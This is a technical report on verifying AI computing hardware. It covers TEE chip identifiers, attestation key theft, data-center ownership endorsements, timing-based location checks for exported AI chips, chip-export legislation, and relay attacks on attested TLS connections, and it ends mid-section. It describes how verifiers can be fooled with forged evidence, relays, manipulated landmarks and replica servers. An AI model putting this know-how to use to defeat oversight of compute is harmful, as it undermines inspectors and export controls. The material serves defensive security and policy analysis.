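Server processors with TEEs have their own identifiers. AMD issues a certificate for each chip's signing key and includes the chip's hardware ID in it. Evidence from Intel's server platforms contains a Platform Instance Identity (PIID), a 16- or 32-byte string that the owner can replace by performing a factory reset.

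These identifiers help only if the verifier checks them. Hess and colleagues' audit of WhatsApp's Private Processing found that the phone checked whether a genuine AMD processor had signed the attestation report, but not whether the processor belonged to Meta. Attestation keys from some compromised AMD chips were already public, and AMD was still issuing seven-year certificates for those chips. The phone would therefore have accepted reports signed with those keys.

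The chip's ID appears in both the attestation report and AMD's certificate. Hess and colleagues warn that checking only the ID in the report is not enough. Someone with a stolen key can write any ID into a report, but cannot alter a certificate that AMD has signed.

They also advise against using a key that AMD lets a cloud company share across its whole fleet in place of a separate key for each chip. An insider could extract the shared key from one chip that was never on any list of approved machines, and outside auditors could not notice.

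### Lists of authorized hosts

To bind the evidence to Meta's machines, Hess and colleagues suggested building a list of approved chip IDs into the WhatsApp app, but they preferred that Meta set up its own certificate authority. This authority would issue each approved server a certificate containing the processor's ID, and the server would use the matching key to sign the certificates for its encrypted connections. The phone would check that the chain of signatures ended at Meta's root key and that the processor's ID matched the one in AMD's certificate. Meta would also submit each server's certificate to a public log, so outsiders could see which processors it had approved.

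Meta took a lighter approach and published the identities of its authorized hosts in an external log. It considers this sufficient because outsiders can check whether the log includes any chip whose key is publicly known to be compromised. Meta plans to add cryptographically verifiable host attestation in a future design, which it says will fully resolve the issue.

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper last updated in October 2026, describes how the log works. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, maintains the log and signs and timestamps its entries. Meta makes the host identities available to eligible researchers. A single revocation list covers every type of item in the log. Meta publishes a new version of the list every three hours, but the signature on each version lasts 24 hours, so a server could present a list that is almost a day old and lacks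 the latest revocations.

The log is not based on a Merkle tree, a data structure that would help outsiders detect altered or missing entries, so they have to rely on Cloudflare. Hess and colleagues recorded this dependence on one honest party as an informational finding, which Meta has left open.

Because Meta decides which hosts to list, the list shows which machines it endorses, but not where they are or whether anyone has tampered with them. A similar list from an AI company would still be useful to an inspector as a commitment. If the company declares 20,000 processors, the inspector can reject any evidence it later submits from other processors, so the company could no longer pass off evidence from a clean machine elsewhere as coming from its own. To find out which of the 20,000 processors signed the evidence, the inspector can match the ID in the certificate to the ID recorded for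 each server.

### Learning the right identifiers, and what they reveal

The owner can give the inspector a list of machine identifiers but may leave some machines out. The manufacturer can list the chips it made and sold but may not know where they are now. Inspectors can also record identifiers themselves while staff install the machines, which takes the most work.

*Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a post by Benny_Intel on Intel's support forum, announced the first version of a tool that extracts PIIDs from platform manifests, certificates and attestation quotes. But a PIID from a quote shows only which platform produced the quote. Whoever compiles the list still has to make sure that the quote came from the machine in front of them. Parno raises the same problem in his objection to third-party certificates.

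A stable identifier also lets others track a machine. In an example from Intel, a company links each employee to the permanent identifier of their computer and lets them reach a service only from that computer. This is useful for security, but anyone who can match the identifier to the employee can follow that person's activity across services.

For servers, the loss of privacy mainly affects the owner. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), an IETF draft by Intel employees, warns that a PIID can be used to track a platform from one attestation to the next. A signed statement of who owns the platform also reveals the owner to everyone who receives it. A full list of an AI company's processors would show how much hardware the company has. The company might give such a list to an inspector in confidence but refuse to publish it.

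A factory reset limits tracking by giving the platform a new PIID. But it also makes a known machine look like a new one, so an inspector would have to treat every reset as a change to the list and ask the owner to explain it.

### When someone steals the key

Everything so far assumes that the attestation key is still inside the chip. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 essay by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, physical attacks published in 2025 extracted attestation keys from up-to-date server processors. In one of these attacks, *TEE.fail*, researchers forged evidence with nonsensical measurements, and it passed verification at Intel's highest trust level.

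Evidence signed with a key stolen from a chip is forged rather than transplanted, so neither a nonce nor a binding to a connection can expose it. A verifier can still use a list of known machines to reject keys stolen from unlisted chips, but evidence signed with a listed chip's stolen key will pass every check.

Intel and AMD place these physical attacks outside their threat models. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that AMD plans no firmware updates and that Intel cannot fix the problem with an update to the processor's internal code, so the weakness will last as long as the hardware. Protection therefore depends on the physical security around each server.

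ANSSI advises customers who worry about targeted attacks by their cloud provider to switch to a provider they trust, or to use their own hardware and protect it physically. An inspector can do neither, because the servers belong to the prover.

### Evidence that a machine is in a known data center

A TEE report identifies the processor and the software but not where the machine is located. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that if TEEs can't withstand physical attacks, the verifier should at least be able to check that the machine belongs to a known data center operator. They call a cryptographic proof of this "Proof of Cloud".

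The verifier then has to trust the operator to keep attackers away from the machines and to issue certificates correctly. It also has to trust the makers of the processors and TPMs, but it does not have to trust the host's software, including the hypervisor. This could work well when an AI developer rents servers from an independent cloud company, since the developer has no physical access to them and the cloud company vouches for the data center. If the developer owns the data center, the verifier has to rely on the developer it is examining to vouch for the machines.

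Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach compare two designs. Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), from the blockchain research company Flashbots, combines a confidential VM's evidence with a quote from a TPM that the infrastructure owner vouches for. Some measurements appear in both, so the verifier can check that they match. The VM's evidence also contains a hash of the TPM's attestation key, so the verifier can detect a quote from another machine's TPM. If an untrusted party runs the host software, Intel's Trusted Execution Technology measures the hypervisor and ties the VM's virtual TPM to the physical one.

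DCEA can thus reveal a tampered hypervisor, but it requires more integration work. It does not protect against a dishonest building owner, because the owner provides one of its two roots of trust.

Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE) is simpler:

1. The data center operator installs a server, which generates its PIID.
2. The operator signs a statement that the platform with this PIID belongs to it.
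3. The hardware includes the PIID in every quote.
4. The verifier checks the operator's signature and compares the PIID in the statement with the one in the quote.

POE does not cover the host's software. In both designs, a dishonest operator could take an endorsed machine out of the data center. The machine would keep its valid PIID and could go on producing acceptable evidence from an uncontrolled location until the endorsement expired or the operator updated its inventory.

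### Endorsements of ownership and custody

That gap could last for years. The POE draft by Bronk and colleagues requires every endorsement to have a start and an end date but sets no maximum length. It recommends keeping the period short, but Intel's software for generating endorsements uses five years by default. There is no built-in way to revoke a single endorsement. An issuer can instead revoke the certificate it signed with, and it can limit the side effects by using a separate certificate for each fleet or batch.

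The draft recommends a factory reset when a machine changes owners. The reset makes the old endorsements useless because they refer to a PIID that no longer exists. An honest operator can also use it to recover from key theft. But the operator has to perform the reset, and an operator that has secretly moved a machine has no reason to do so.

The owner, a cloud company or a fleet manager may sign these endorsements, but Intel does not. The draft lets the relying party decide whose signatures to accept and whether the signer must be the owner named in the endorsement. An inspector could in principle accept only endorsements signed by an independent body. That body would need its own way to confirm where each machine was, because the PIID contains no location information.

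*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* compares what the large clouds offered in 2026. Amazon signs evidence from its Nitro system with its own key, so a single signature covers both the software and the operator, but Nitro does not encrypt memory. Azure provides virtual TPMs whose certificates lead back to a Microsoft root key. Google had no signed statement tying the processors behind its confidential VMs to its own data centers, although work on one was reportedly underway. The essay also found no announced equivalent of POE for AMD processors.

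Another project, also called Proof of Cloud, relies on human witnesses to verify that a specific provider controls specific hardware, and plans to record the results in a public registry. Its charter also describes a level of verification that uses DCEA's method and one with continuous monitoring, but only the human witnesses were operating when the essay appeared. The registry could not yet be searched, and checking processors one at a time does not scale well.

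Here the verifier has to trust the witnesses and assume that nothing changed after their visit. Independent witnesses could be useful even if the prover owns the building, as long as the prover lets them in. But the visit alone would not stop the prover from removing or tampering with a machine the next day.

### Revocation and restricted operator lists

Once a manufacturer learns that someone has stolen a key, it can revoke the key's certificate. Intel runs a service that gives verifiers certificates, revocation lists and information about current security versions. Revocation protects the verifier only if somebody discovers the theft and the manufacturer acts quickly. Discovery alone may not be enough, since AMD has continued to certify chips whose keys are publicly known. Revocation also offers little protection against a prover that extracts keys from its own processors, because the prover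 would not disclose it.

Blockchain networks that use TEEs responded to the 2025 attacks by restricting who could join. Some had previously admitted any machine with valid evidence. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that every network that published a response either already had further controls on operators or added them. Secret Network, one of those affected, lets servers on Azure join automatically because Microsoft vouches for them with a signature, while other servers must be on an approved list or win a vote.

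Under this arrangement, the verifier trusts whoever keeps the list and every operator on it. The list keeps out strangers who hold stolen keys, but it does not help an inspector check whether an approved operator is cheating, as AI verification requires, since the prover is already on the list.

Governments complicate every arrangement that depends on trusting the operator. The essay points out that a state can secretly compel a cloud company to cooperate, and speculates that it could also obtain signing keys from a chip maker. If two rival states want to check each other's AI data centers, neither is likely to accept endorsements from a company the other can compel.

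### Physical custody

To control access to the machines themselves, Hess and colleagues recommend that Meta keep its servers in locked enclosures and have security staff and outside reviewers inspect new hardware when it arrives. Staff would watch the installation, then apply tamper-evident seals with serial numbers known only to them. Each server would hold the private key for its host certificate in memory that loses its contents without power, and a switch would cut the power if anyone opened the enclosure. The server could not resume work until it received a new certificate, which would require an investigation and new seals.

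They also propose short validity periods, such as 24 hours for a server's host certificate and one hour for the certificate it uses for encrypted connections. A dishonest certificate authority might still issue certificates in advance for later dates. To prevent this, the host certificate could include a timestamp signed by a third party, and the attestation report could include a hash that covers both certificates. If the authority then refused to renew the host certificate of a machine that had left the enclosure, that certificate would expire within a day instead of remaining valid for years.

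The verifier has to trust the people who inspect the hardware, apply the seals and issue the certificates. If they all work for the prover, the prover can open an enclosure, tamper with the processor and seal it again. The measures can work in a prover's building only if an outside party controls the seals and the certificates and can return to inspect them. Even then, a seal only shows tampering that happens after it is applied, so the inspector also has to trust the supply chain to deliver sound hardware.

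A different kind of chip might reduce this dependence. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach point to research on TEEs with verifiable hardware and physical unclonable functions, circuits that derive a key from tiny variations in the silicon instead of storing it. Probing such a circuit tends to destroy the variations and therefore the key. Chips that could resist physical attacks by their owner would suit an inspector much better than today's chips, but *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* says they are years from production.

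## Using response times to check where a chip is

Even a complete list of machine identifiers doesn't show where the machines are. A verifier can get evidence of a machine's location without trusting the owner by timing the machine's replies, because no signal travels faster than light. Security researchers call this distance bounding.

The verifier sends a nonce from a known place and starts its clock. The chip signs the nonce with its attestation key, and the verifier stops the clock when the signature arrives. If t is the total time, t_processing the time the chip needed to sign, and v the speed of the signal, the distance d to the chip obeys

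```
d <= v * (t - t_processing) / 2
```

Light in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal travels both ways, so a round trip of 10 ms puts the chip at most 200 × 10 / 2 = 1,000 km away if the verifier subtracts nothing for processing. If the chip needs at least 2 ms to sign, the limit falls to 800 km. The verifier should subtract only the shortest time the chip could take, because an overestimate would make the chip look nearer than it is. The nonce also has to be unpredictable, or the chip could send its answer before the nonce arrived.

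A relay can make a chip look farther away but not nearer, as long as the key stays in the chip. Suppose the chip is 3,000 km away, and its owner puts an ordinary computer next to the verifier to pass messages back and forth. The nonce still has to reach the chip and the signature has to return, which takes at least 30 ms. But if the owner has copied the key to the nearby computer, that computer can answer at once, so the formula only limits the distance to whatever device holds the key.

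### Timing a TPM

Parno had ruled out timing as a defence against the cuckoo attack because TPMs were so slow to sign. Fink, Sherman and colleagues (2011) tried it anyway in *Catching the Cuckoo*. In their version of the attack, an adversary removes a public kiosk, such as a voting terminal, and replaces it with an imposter that relays every challenge to the real kiosk over a fast link. The user knows the public key of the kiosk's TPM, but not whether that TPM is nearby.

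The user carries a smart card that requests a long series of quotes, each with a new nonce. The TPM signs its tick count at the start and end of the series so that the card can work out the total time. The card checks the quotes and compares the total time with times recorded earlier under controlled conditions. It then releases one of two passphrases, depending on whether the kiosk passed, so the user can see the result.

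Fink and colleagues tested parts of the chain separately. They timed exchanges between a desktop computer's operating system and its TPM, and between a computer and several smart cards. A run of 200 TPM quotes took about 148.8 seconds, or 0.74 seconds per quote. Within the largest cluster of runs, the total time had a standard deviation of half a millisecond, so they calculated that an extra 0.82 ms per run would be detectable at the 95 percent confidence limit. Each run moved about 1.5 megabytes, so an imposter would need a link of at least 14.8 gigabits per second to keep the added delay below that. No wireless technology of the time was that fast, so the imposter would need a cable, which somebody inspecting the kiosk could see.

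The weak point is false alarms. Fink and colleagues did not measure their rate but expected it to be a problem. In their table of TPM timings, 46 of the 398 runs fall in clusters at least 4 ms later than the main one, probably because the operating system was busy with something else. A limit of 0.82 ms would have rejected all 46, or about 12 percent of honest runs, even though the researchers had shut down many background services. The smart card times split into two large groups 0.6 seconds apart. The researchers also did not measure the rate of missed attacks, because they calculated the effect of an imposter's link instead of building one.

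Slow signing limits precision because the verifier can't tell a delay in signing from a delay in transit. If one quote takes 744 ms and that time varies by one percent, the uncertainty is about 7.4 ms, enough for a signal to travel about 740 km each way through fiber. Fink and colleagues could detect much smaller delays only because they timed 200 quotes together on a machine with little else running.

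### Landmark servers for AI chips

An error of a few hundred kilometers matters less when checking only which country a chip is in. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but its export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), cannot reliably track chips after the first sale. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) cites an estimate that smugglers brought 100,000 controlled chips into China in 2024, with a range of tens of thousands to a million.

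In 2024, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published a proposal by Brass and Aarne called *Location Verification for AI Chips*. It proposes checking where a chip is by timing its responses to landmarks, which are servers in known locations. The paper first considers GPS, but researchers have built a device for about $200 that fakes GPS signals, and the real signals often don't reach the inside of a data center. Response times are much less precise, with errors of roughly 10 to 1,000 km, but they are harder to fake. Using them would probably require no new hardware, since current AI chips already have security modules that could hold a key and answer challenges after a firmware update.

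Brass and Aarne illustrate the method with a landmark in Osaka and a chip that a Japanese company has bought. In one case the company installs the chip in Tokyo, and in the other it resells the chip to a buyer in Shanghai. They use measured ping times between data centers in these cities, given here for one direction:

| Chip's true location | One-way time to Osaka | Maximum distance at the speed of light in fiber | Maximum distance at the speed of light in a vacuum |
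|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 4.665 ms | 933 km | about 1,400 km |
| Shanghai | 24.24 ms | 4,848 km | about 7,270 km |

At fiber speed, the chip in Tokyo can't be in China, but the margin is small because China's northeastern corner is only about 960 km from Osaka. The chip in Shanghai fails the test because a circle of 4,848 km includes much of China. Failing the test is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove smuggling, because a chip in Tokyo with a very slow connection would give the same result.

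The last column uses the vacuum limit, for a verifier who worries about radio or laser links, which can carry signals faster than fiber. No signal can travel faster than this limit, but the test often fails to clear chips whose reported location is true. In this example, it would no longer rule out Shanghai, about 1,360 km from Osaka, for a chip that really is in Tokyo. After trying the vacuum limit on real ping times, Brass and Aarne suspect it would fail to clear truthfully located chips in perhaps more than half of cases.

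They expect that at most several dozen landmark servers would be enough to show that chips are outside restricted countries. The Americas, Africa, Australia and Western Europe would need only a few each because they are far from those countries, while parts of Asia and Eastern Europe would need one per major city or subregion. They tentatively estimate that each server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. For 40 servers, that comes to at most $120,000 at the start and $260,000 a year, which fits their overall estimate of under $1 million for several years.

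Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, give higher estimates of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark network, plus up to $1 million for firmware. They credit these figures to Brass and Aarne, whose 2024 paper contains only the earlier, lower estimates. The number of landmarks may explain part of the difference. AI Frontiers mentions research suggesting that good accuracy worldwide takes just under 500 landmarks, which would cost between $1 million and $3.25 million a year at Brass and Aarne's rates. All of these sums are small for a company like Nvidia.

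### Detours, slack and faster links

Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest path. In an example from Brass and Aarne, a packet from Moscow to New York travels 11,050 km to cover a distance of 7,500 km. The effect can be far worse over short distances. Signals between Seoul and Shanghai took slightly longer on average than signals between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away.

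An unsigned and undated implementation plan, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, proposes that landmarks time messages to one another to learn how delay relates to distance in their region. Each landmark would then time a chip about 20 times and use the fastest reply, since congestion can only add delay. The plan recommends flagging a chip only if suspicious readings persist for hours or days. It also notes that most GPUs can't run the exchange themselves, so the server's CPU must relay the messages. The CPU must not have access to the GPU's key, or it could answer in the GPU's place.

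Calibration makes the estimates more realistic but gives up some of the protection that physics provides. If a verifier assumes that signals take typical internet routes, an owner with a private fiber line can make a chip look nearer than it is. Brass and Aarne take this risk seriously because companies can lease unused "dark" fiber in many places and governments may already have their own. But even through a perfectly straight fiber, a signal between Shanghai and Osaka would take 6.8 ms each way. A verifier in one city that relies only on the fiber limit, and accepts nothing slower than 6 ms, would reject a chip in the other however good its connection was.

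The verifier therefore wants a strict time limit, but honest chips must be able to meet it. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for checking location over mobile networks, notes that each millisecond between the true travel time and the limit lets an attacker add about 100 km of fiber. In simulations, a low-latency 5G service reduced the variation in response times to 2.60 ms, and the verifier rejected every round of a 300 km relay. Honest chips also missed the limit occasionally, so a chip that erased its key after a single failure would eventually disable itself. The proposal instead gives chips short-lived permits to run, and a chip that misses a round pauses until it passes the next one.

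Slack matters most near borders. Gdansk in Poland is about 100 km from Kaliningrad in Russia, so the total slack for a landmark in Gdansk would need to stay below a millisecond. Placing many landmarks near such borders helps, but an attacker who takes over a landmark can make it report any response time. Brass and Aarne cite a study in which manipulating a third of the landmarks moved the estimated location by about 700 km. The unsigned plan's preferred method of combining measurements stays accurate as long as only a fraction of the landmarks are compromised.

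Deliberate delays are easier to deal with when a verifier is checking whether a chip is outside a restricted country. In another study that Brass and Aarne cite, attackers who added delays could move a machine's estimated location by up to 1,000 km and had a 74 percent chance of escaping detection. This attack works when the verifier tries to estimate a position, but if the verifier sets a fixed time limit, a reply delayed past it fails the check.

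Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version of the landmark method already works on Nvidia's H100 chips. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a test on a rented cloud GPU, using public measurement servers as landmarks. The response times ruled out nine of eleven false data center locations and were consistent with the true one. Of the 169 landmarks that replied, one gave a physically impossible time because its registered location was wrong, and the method discarded it as an outlier. The test shows that response times can be used to check a machine's location when nobody is trying to hide it.

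### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia announced its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. It lets customers monitor their chips across data centers. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), it also assesses the chips' location from server data and communication delays. Avellar and Grunewald write that it measures delays to Nvidia-run servers. The tool was optional at first. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Nvidia confirmed the tool could indicate which country a chip was in but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling.

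On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool lets these customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. The company said it would continue to check chips at customers' sites and that the tool already covered more than 100,000 data center GPUs. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the announcement came shortly before the company's chief executive was due to appear before Congress.

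The new rule doesn't cover neoclouds in the United States or other kinds of customers abroad. Nvidia's announcement gives no error rates and doesn't explain what happens when a customer tries to deceive the tool. An auditor would want to know both, since the customer runs the servers where the software is installed.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group of House members introduced a companion bill within a week. The bill's requirement has since loosened. A version filed with the House Rules Committee in August 2025 would have made the Commerce Department require every covered chip to have a mechanism "that permits location verification" before export. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed 42 to 0 in March 2026 would instead require a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has illegally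 diverted the chip to a destination of concern.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a self-described non-expert in law, quotes the committee's definition of such a mechanism. The definition includes about four options, among them response-time checks and periodic on-site audits. The Commerce Department would choose among them and would have a year to impose the requirement. Rehman objects that "periodic" need not mean unannounced, so a company might have time to move chips before the auditors arrive. A text filed with the House Rules Committee in June 2026 keeps the one-year deadline and the focus on diversion.

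The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says that Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays this account from MIT Technology Review and adds that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the government $12 million through 2031, if Congress provides the money.

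In early December 2026 the bill was not yet law, but it was one of three chip security bills that Congress was considering adding to the annual defense bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), citing Politico, reported on December 3 that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had for the first time signaled support for adding a set of chip export measures. The article did not list the measures.

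### Stolen keys, privacy and silent chips

The location check fails completely if someone extracts the chip's key. Defenders of the method point out that Nvidia stores the key on the chip, where removing it requires highly specialized tools. But researchers have already extracted attestation keys from server processors, and a smuggler can take a chip to a laboratory. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes a secure processor to accompany each AI chip, argues that better physical protection of the key would make location checks much more trustworthy.

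*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, proposes identifying a GPU by small physical differences in the hardware instead of a stored key. The prototype recognized GPUs with up to 100 percent accuracy in small tests. Before relying on this method, a verifier would need to know how well it works across thousands of chips and whether an owner could imitate another chip's fingerprint.

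Critics concerned about privacy compare a mandatory tracking feature to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government proposal for a backdoor into encrypted communications. Supporters reply that the response times reveal only roughly where a chip is and nothing about the data on it. The chip could also contact the landmark anonymously, calculate its own distance, and sign only a statement that it is in a permitted area. The verifier would then have to trust the chip's measurement as well as its key. Critics also fear that governments could use the feature to switch chips off remotely. In response, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause under which the bill does not require a kill switch or any mechanism that limits a chip by location.

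Chips that are switched off or disconnected can't respond. Avellar and Grunewald note that this prevents location checks during shipping and storage, when diversion may be easiest. Some legitimate data centers also keep their machines off the internet for security. Brass and Aarne suggest that regulators treat a missing response as a warning sign, especially from a chip that used to report. Regulators would need a registry of chips to do this, and owners would have to report resales and retirements so that regulators could tell innocent cases from suspicious ones.

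Avellar and Grunewald also propose asking owners to send randomly selected chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. This applies the logic of distance bounding to physical delivery, since a chip smuggled abroad may not make it back in time. The disruption would be small because data centers already replace failed chips, about nine in every 2,000 per year at one US computing center.

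Physical inspections are also vulnerable to transplants. US prosecutors allege that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro showed inspectors non-working replica servers with serial number stickers in place of machines already shipped to China. A replica can't sign a nonce, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking serial numbers first, then confirming with cryptographic evidence from the powered-on chip.

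### What a location result leaves open

A successful check shows that the holder of a particular key was within a certain distance at the time of the check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the method as relatively low in precision. A limit of several hundred kilometers does little to identify which data center a chip is in. A landmark inside the building could set a tighter limit, but 100 m of fiber adds only a microsecond to the round trip, so the chip's signing time would have to be predictable to within about a microsecond.

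Even a perfectly accurate location would not show what the chip computes, because its reply to a landmark contains no information about the model, the data or the amount of work. The response time would be the same whether a chip in Tokyo was running an approved model or training a prohibited one. Location checks would also not detect a company in a restricted country renting chips in a permitted one over the internet, as the unsigned plan acknowledges.

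## Tying evidence to an encrypted connection

An inspector usually questions a model over an encrypted connection. Fresh evidence from a known chip in a known country does not show that the connection ends at that chip. Suppose evaluators connect to a company's server to test a model. The server presents evidence from a TEE that runs approved software, and every check succeeds. But the connection ends on another machine, which fetched the evidence from the TEE and answers the questions with a different model.

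Goldman, Perez and Sailer described this problem in a 2006 workshop paper on linking attestation to the ends of a secure tunnel. Ordinary encryption does not solve it. It lets a client check the other side's network name but gives no assurance about the software and hardware behind that name, as Mihalcea, Sardar and colleagues point out in *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* (2026). Adding attestation helps only if both checks concern the same machine. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) likewise notes that a valid identity and valid evidence can authenticate different endpoints.

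### How a TLS connection gets its keys

Most attempts to join the two checks build on TLS. A TLS connection starts with a handshake, in which the two sides agree on keys and the server proves its identity. In version 1.3 it goes roughly like this:

1. The client sends a message called ClientHello. It contains a random number and a key share, g^x, which the client computes from a secret number x.
2. The server answers with ServerHello, which contains its own random number and key share, g^y. Each side combines its own secret with the other's share to get the shared secret g^xy. An eavesdropper who sees both shares can't compute it.
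3. Both sides derive handshake keys, which encrypt the rest of the handshake.
4. The server sends its certificate, a signature over the messages so far, and a closing message called Finished. The signature shows that the server holds the private key that belongs to the certificate.
5. Both sides derive application keys. The client sends its own Finished message, and then the actual data can flow.

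The handshake and application keys both depend on the shared secret, but they cover different stretches of the conversation:

```
handshake secret   = f1(g^xy, messages up to ServerHello)
application secret = f2(g^xy, messages up to the server's Finished)
```

If a third machine runs one handshake with the client and another with the server, the two connections have different key shares and therefore different keys. In ordinary TLS, the client detects the intruder because the intruder can't sign with the server's private key. Attestation needs a comparable check so that evidence from one connection fails verification on the other.

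### Attestation before, during and after the handshake

Designers can have the hardware sign the evidence at one of three times. In Intel's RA-TLS, the hardware signs the evidence before the client connects. The TEE puts the hash of its public key in the evidence and sends the evidence in place of an ordinary certificate. Because the evidence is signed before the client connects, the client is open to replays.

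TLS-a, an IETF proposal, added freshness by moving the signing into the handshake. The client supplies a nonce, the hardware signs it during the handshake, and the server sends the evidence in its Certificate message. This is called intra-handshake or early attestation. Meta's Private Processing also falls into this category. Meta calls its protocol RA-TLS, but its servers produce new evidence for every request.

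In post-handshake attestation, the two sides complete an ordinary handshake, and the client then asks for evidence over the established connection. This takes at least one more exchange of messages, but both sides already have all their keys when the client asks.

### Diversion to another server

In *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, presented at the AsiaCCS security conference, Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) analyzed RA-TLS and TLS-a. They wrote down separate security goals for TLS and for attestation, then checked which goals still held when a protocol combined the two. For the IETF proposal they used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks by someone who controls the network.

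Ordinary TLS gives the client a certified, long-term identity for the server. RA-TLS and TLS-a put evidence where the certificate would go, and sign the handshake with a short-lived key from the TEE. Both are designed to show that the evidence is intact and fresh and belongs to that key. Because none of these goals concerns who runs the server, the client learns only that it is connected to some TEE with the right software.

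An attacker can therefore redirect the connection to any server that runs the same software in a TEE. Sardar and colleagues point out that one compromised TEE anywhere could then break the security of all such connections. If every TEE were sound, the redirection might do a cloud customer little harm. Meta and others publish lists of approved hosts, which address the same weakness by limiting which machines are accepted.

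In a talk on their paper *Identity Crisis in Attested TLS for Confidential Computing*, Sardar, Moustafa and colleagues (2025) proposed post-handshake attestation as the remedy, in which the server proves its long-term identity in the usual way before it sends any evidence. They also built a repaired model of attestation during the handshake that rules out diversion.

A certificate protects a client against outsiders, but it protects an inspector less, because the company under inspection holds the certificates for all its own servers and can install the same one on a compliant machine and a noncompliant one. The inspector still needs to know that the machine that produced the evidence is the one at the other end of the connection.

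### Seven ways to bind the evidence

In a second study, *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) started from the repaired model and examined whether relay attacks remain possible once diversion is fixed. Their motivating example was AI agents that exchange confidential data. The ESORICS security conference accepted the paper, and several IETF participants reproduced the results, some with their own formal models.

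The study covers only TLS 1.3 handshakes with a key exchange like the one above, in which the server authenticates itself but the client does not. In its threat model, the attacker controls the network and may also have the server's short-lived private key, but not the attestation key in the hardware. The attacks work even if all the underlying cryptography is strong.

The researchers looked at what a server can put in the free field of its evidence. They tested four values and three combinations:

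- The client's TLS nonce is the random number in its ClientHello.
- An attestation nonce is a separate random value that the client sends for this purpose.
- The server's public key is the one that the client uses to check the handshake signature.
- The early exporter is a value that both sides derive from the ClientHello alone, before the server has answered.

To judge each option, they asked whether the client and the attester must have the same key whenever they handle the same evidence. In symbols, for any evidence ev and any keys k1 and k2:

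```
client accepts ev on a connection with key k1
and attester issues ev on a connection with key k2
    ->  k1 = k2
```

If an option violates this rule, a client can accept genuine evidence while its connection ends somewhere else. The researchers stated the rule as three goals, one for each of three keys: G1 for the shared secret g^xy, G2 for the client's handshake key, and G3 for the client's application key. G3 implies G2, which implies G1.

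The table gives the results from *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, September 2026), an IETF draft that accompanies the study.

| Content of the free field | Where the researchers found it | G1: shared secret | G2: handshake key | G3: application key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce | Meta's Private Processing, by its earlier specification | No | No | No |
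| Attestation nonce | No known product | No | No | No |
| Early exporter | No known product | Yes | No | No |
| Server's public key | No known product | No | No | No |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | No known product | Yes | No | No |
| Attestation nonce and server's public key | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI, reference code of the Confidential Computing Consortium, Meta's updated specification | No | No | No |
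| Attestation nonce, server's public key and early exporter | Version 06 of the IETF's TLS-a draft | Yes | No | No |
| The researchers' own repair | Proposal only | Yes | Yes | No |

Contrast and Cocos AI are products for running confidential workloads in TEEs, and the Confidential Computing Consortium is an industry group. Every product in the table is in a row that meets none of the three goals.

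*Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, 2026), a message sent to IETF mailing lists in March, reported that all the options failed even G1. By September, the researchers had revised the table to show that the three options with an early exporter meet G1. The revision is plausible because the ClientHello contains the client's key share, so a value derived from it ties the evidence to the client's half of the key exchange. The change makes little practical difference because none of the options ties the evidence to the key that protects the data.

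The Trail of Bits audit of Private Processing did not find the relay problem. Sardar reports that the auditors said they used no formal methods. He also objects that the TLS nonce, which Meta added after the audit to rule out old evidence, does not establish freshness the way a separate attestation nonce would. But the client chooses a new TLS nonce at random for each connection, so the auditors had reason to accept it.

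### Why a nonce and a public key are not enough

A machine in the middle can relay a nonce to a genuine TEE, so a nonce alone does not tie the evidence to a connection.

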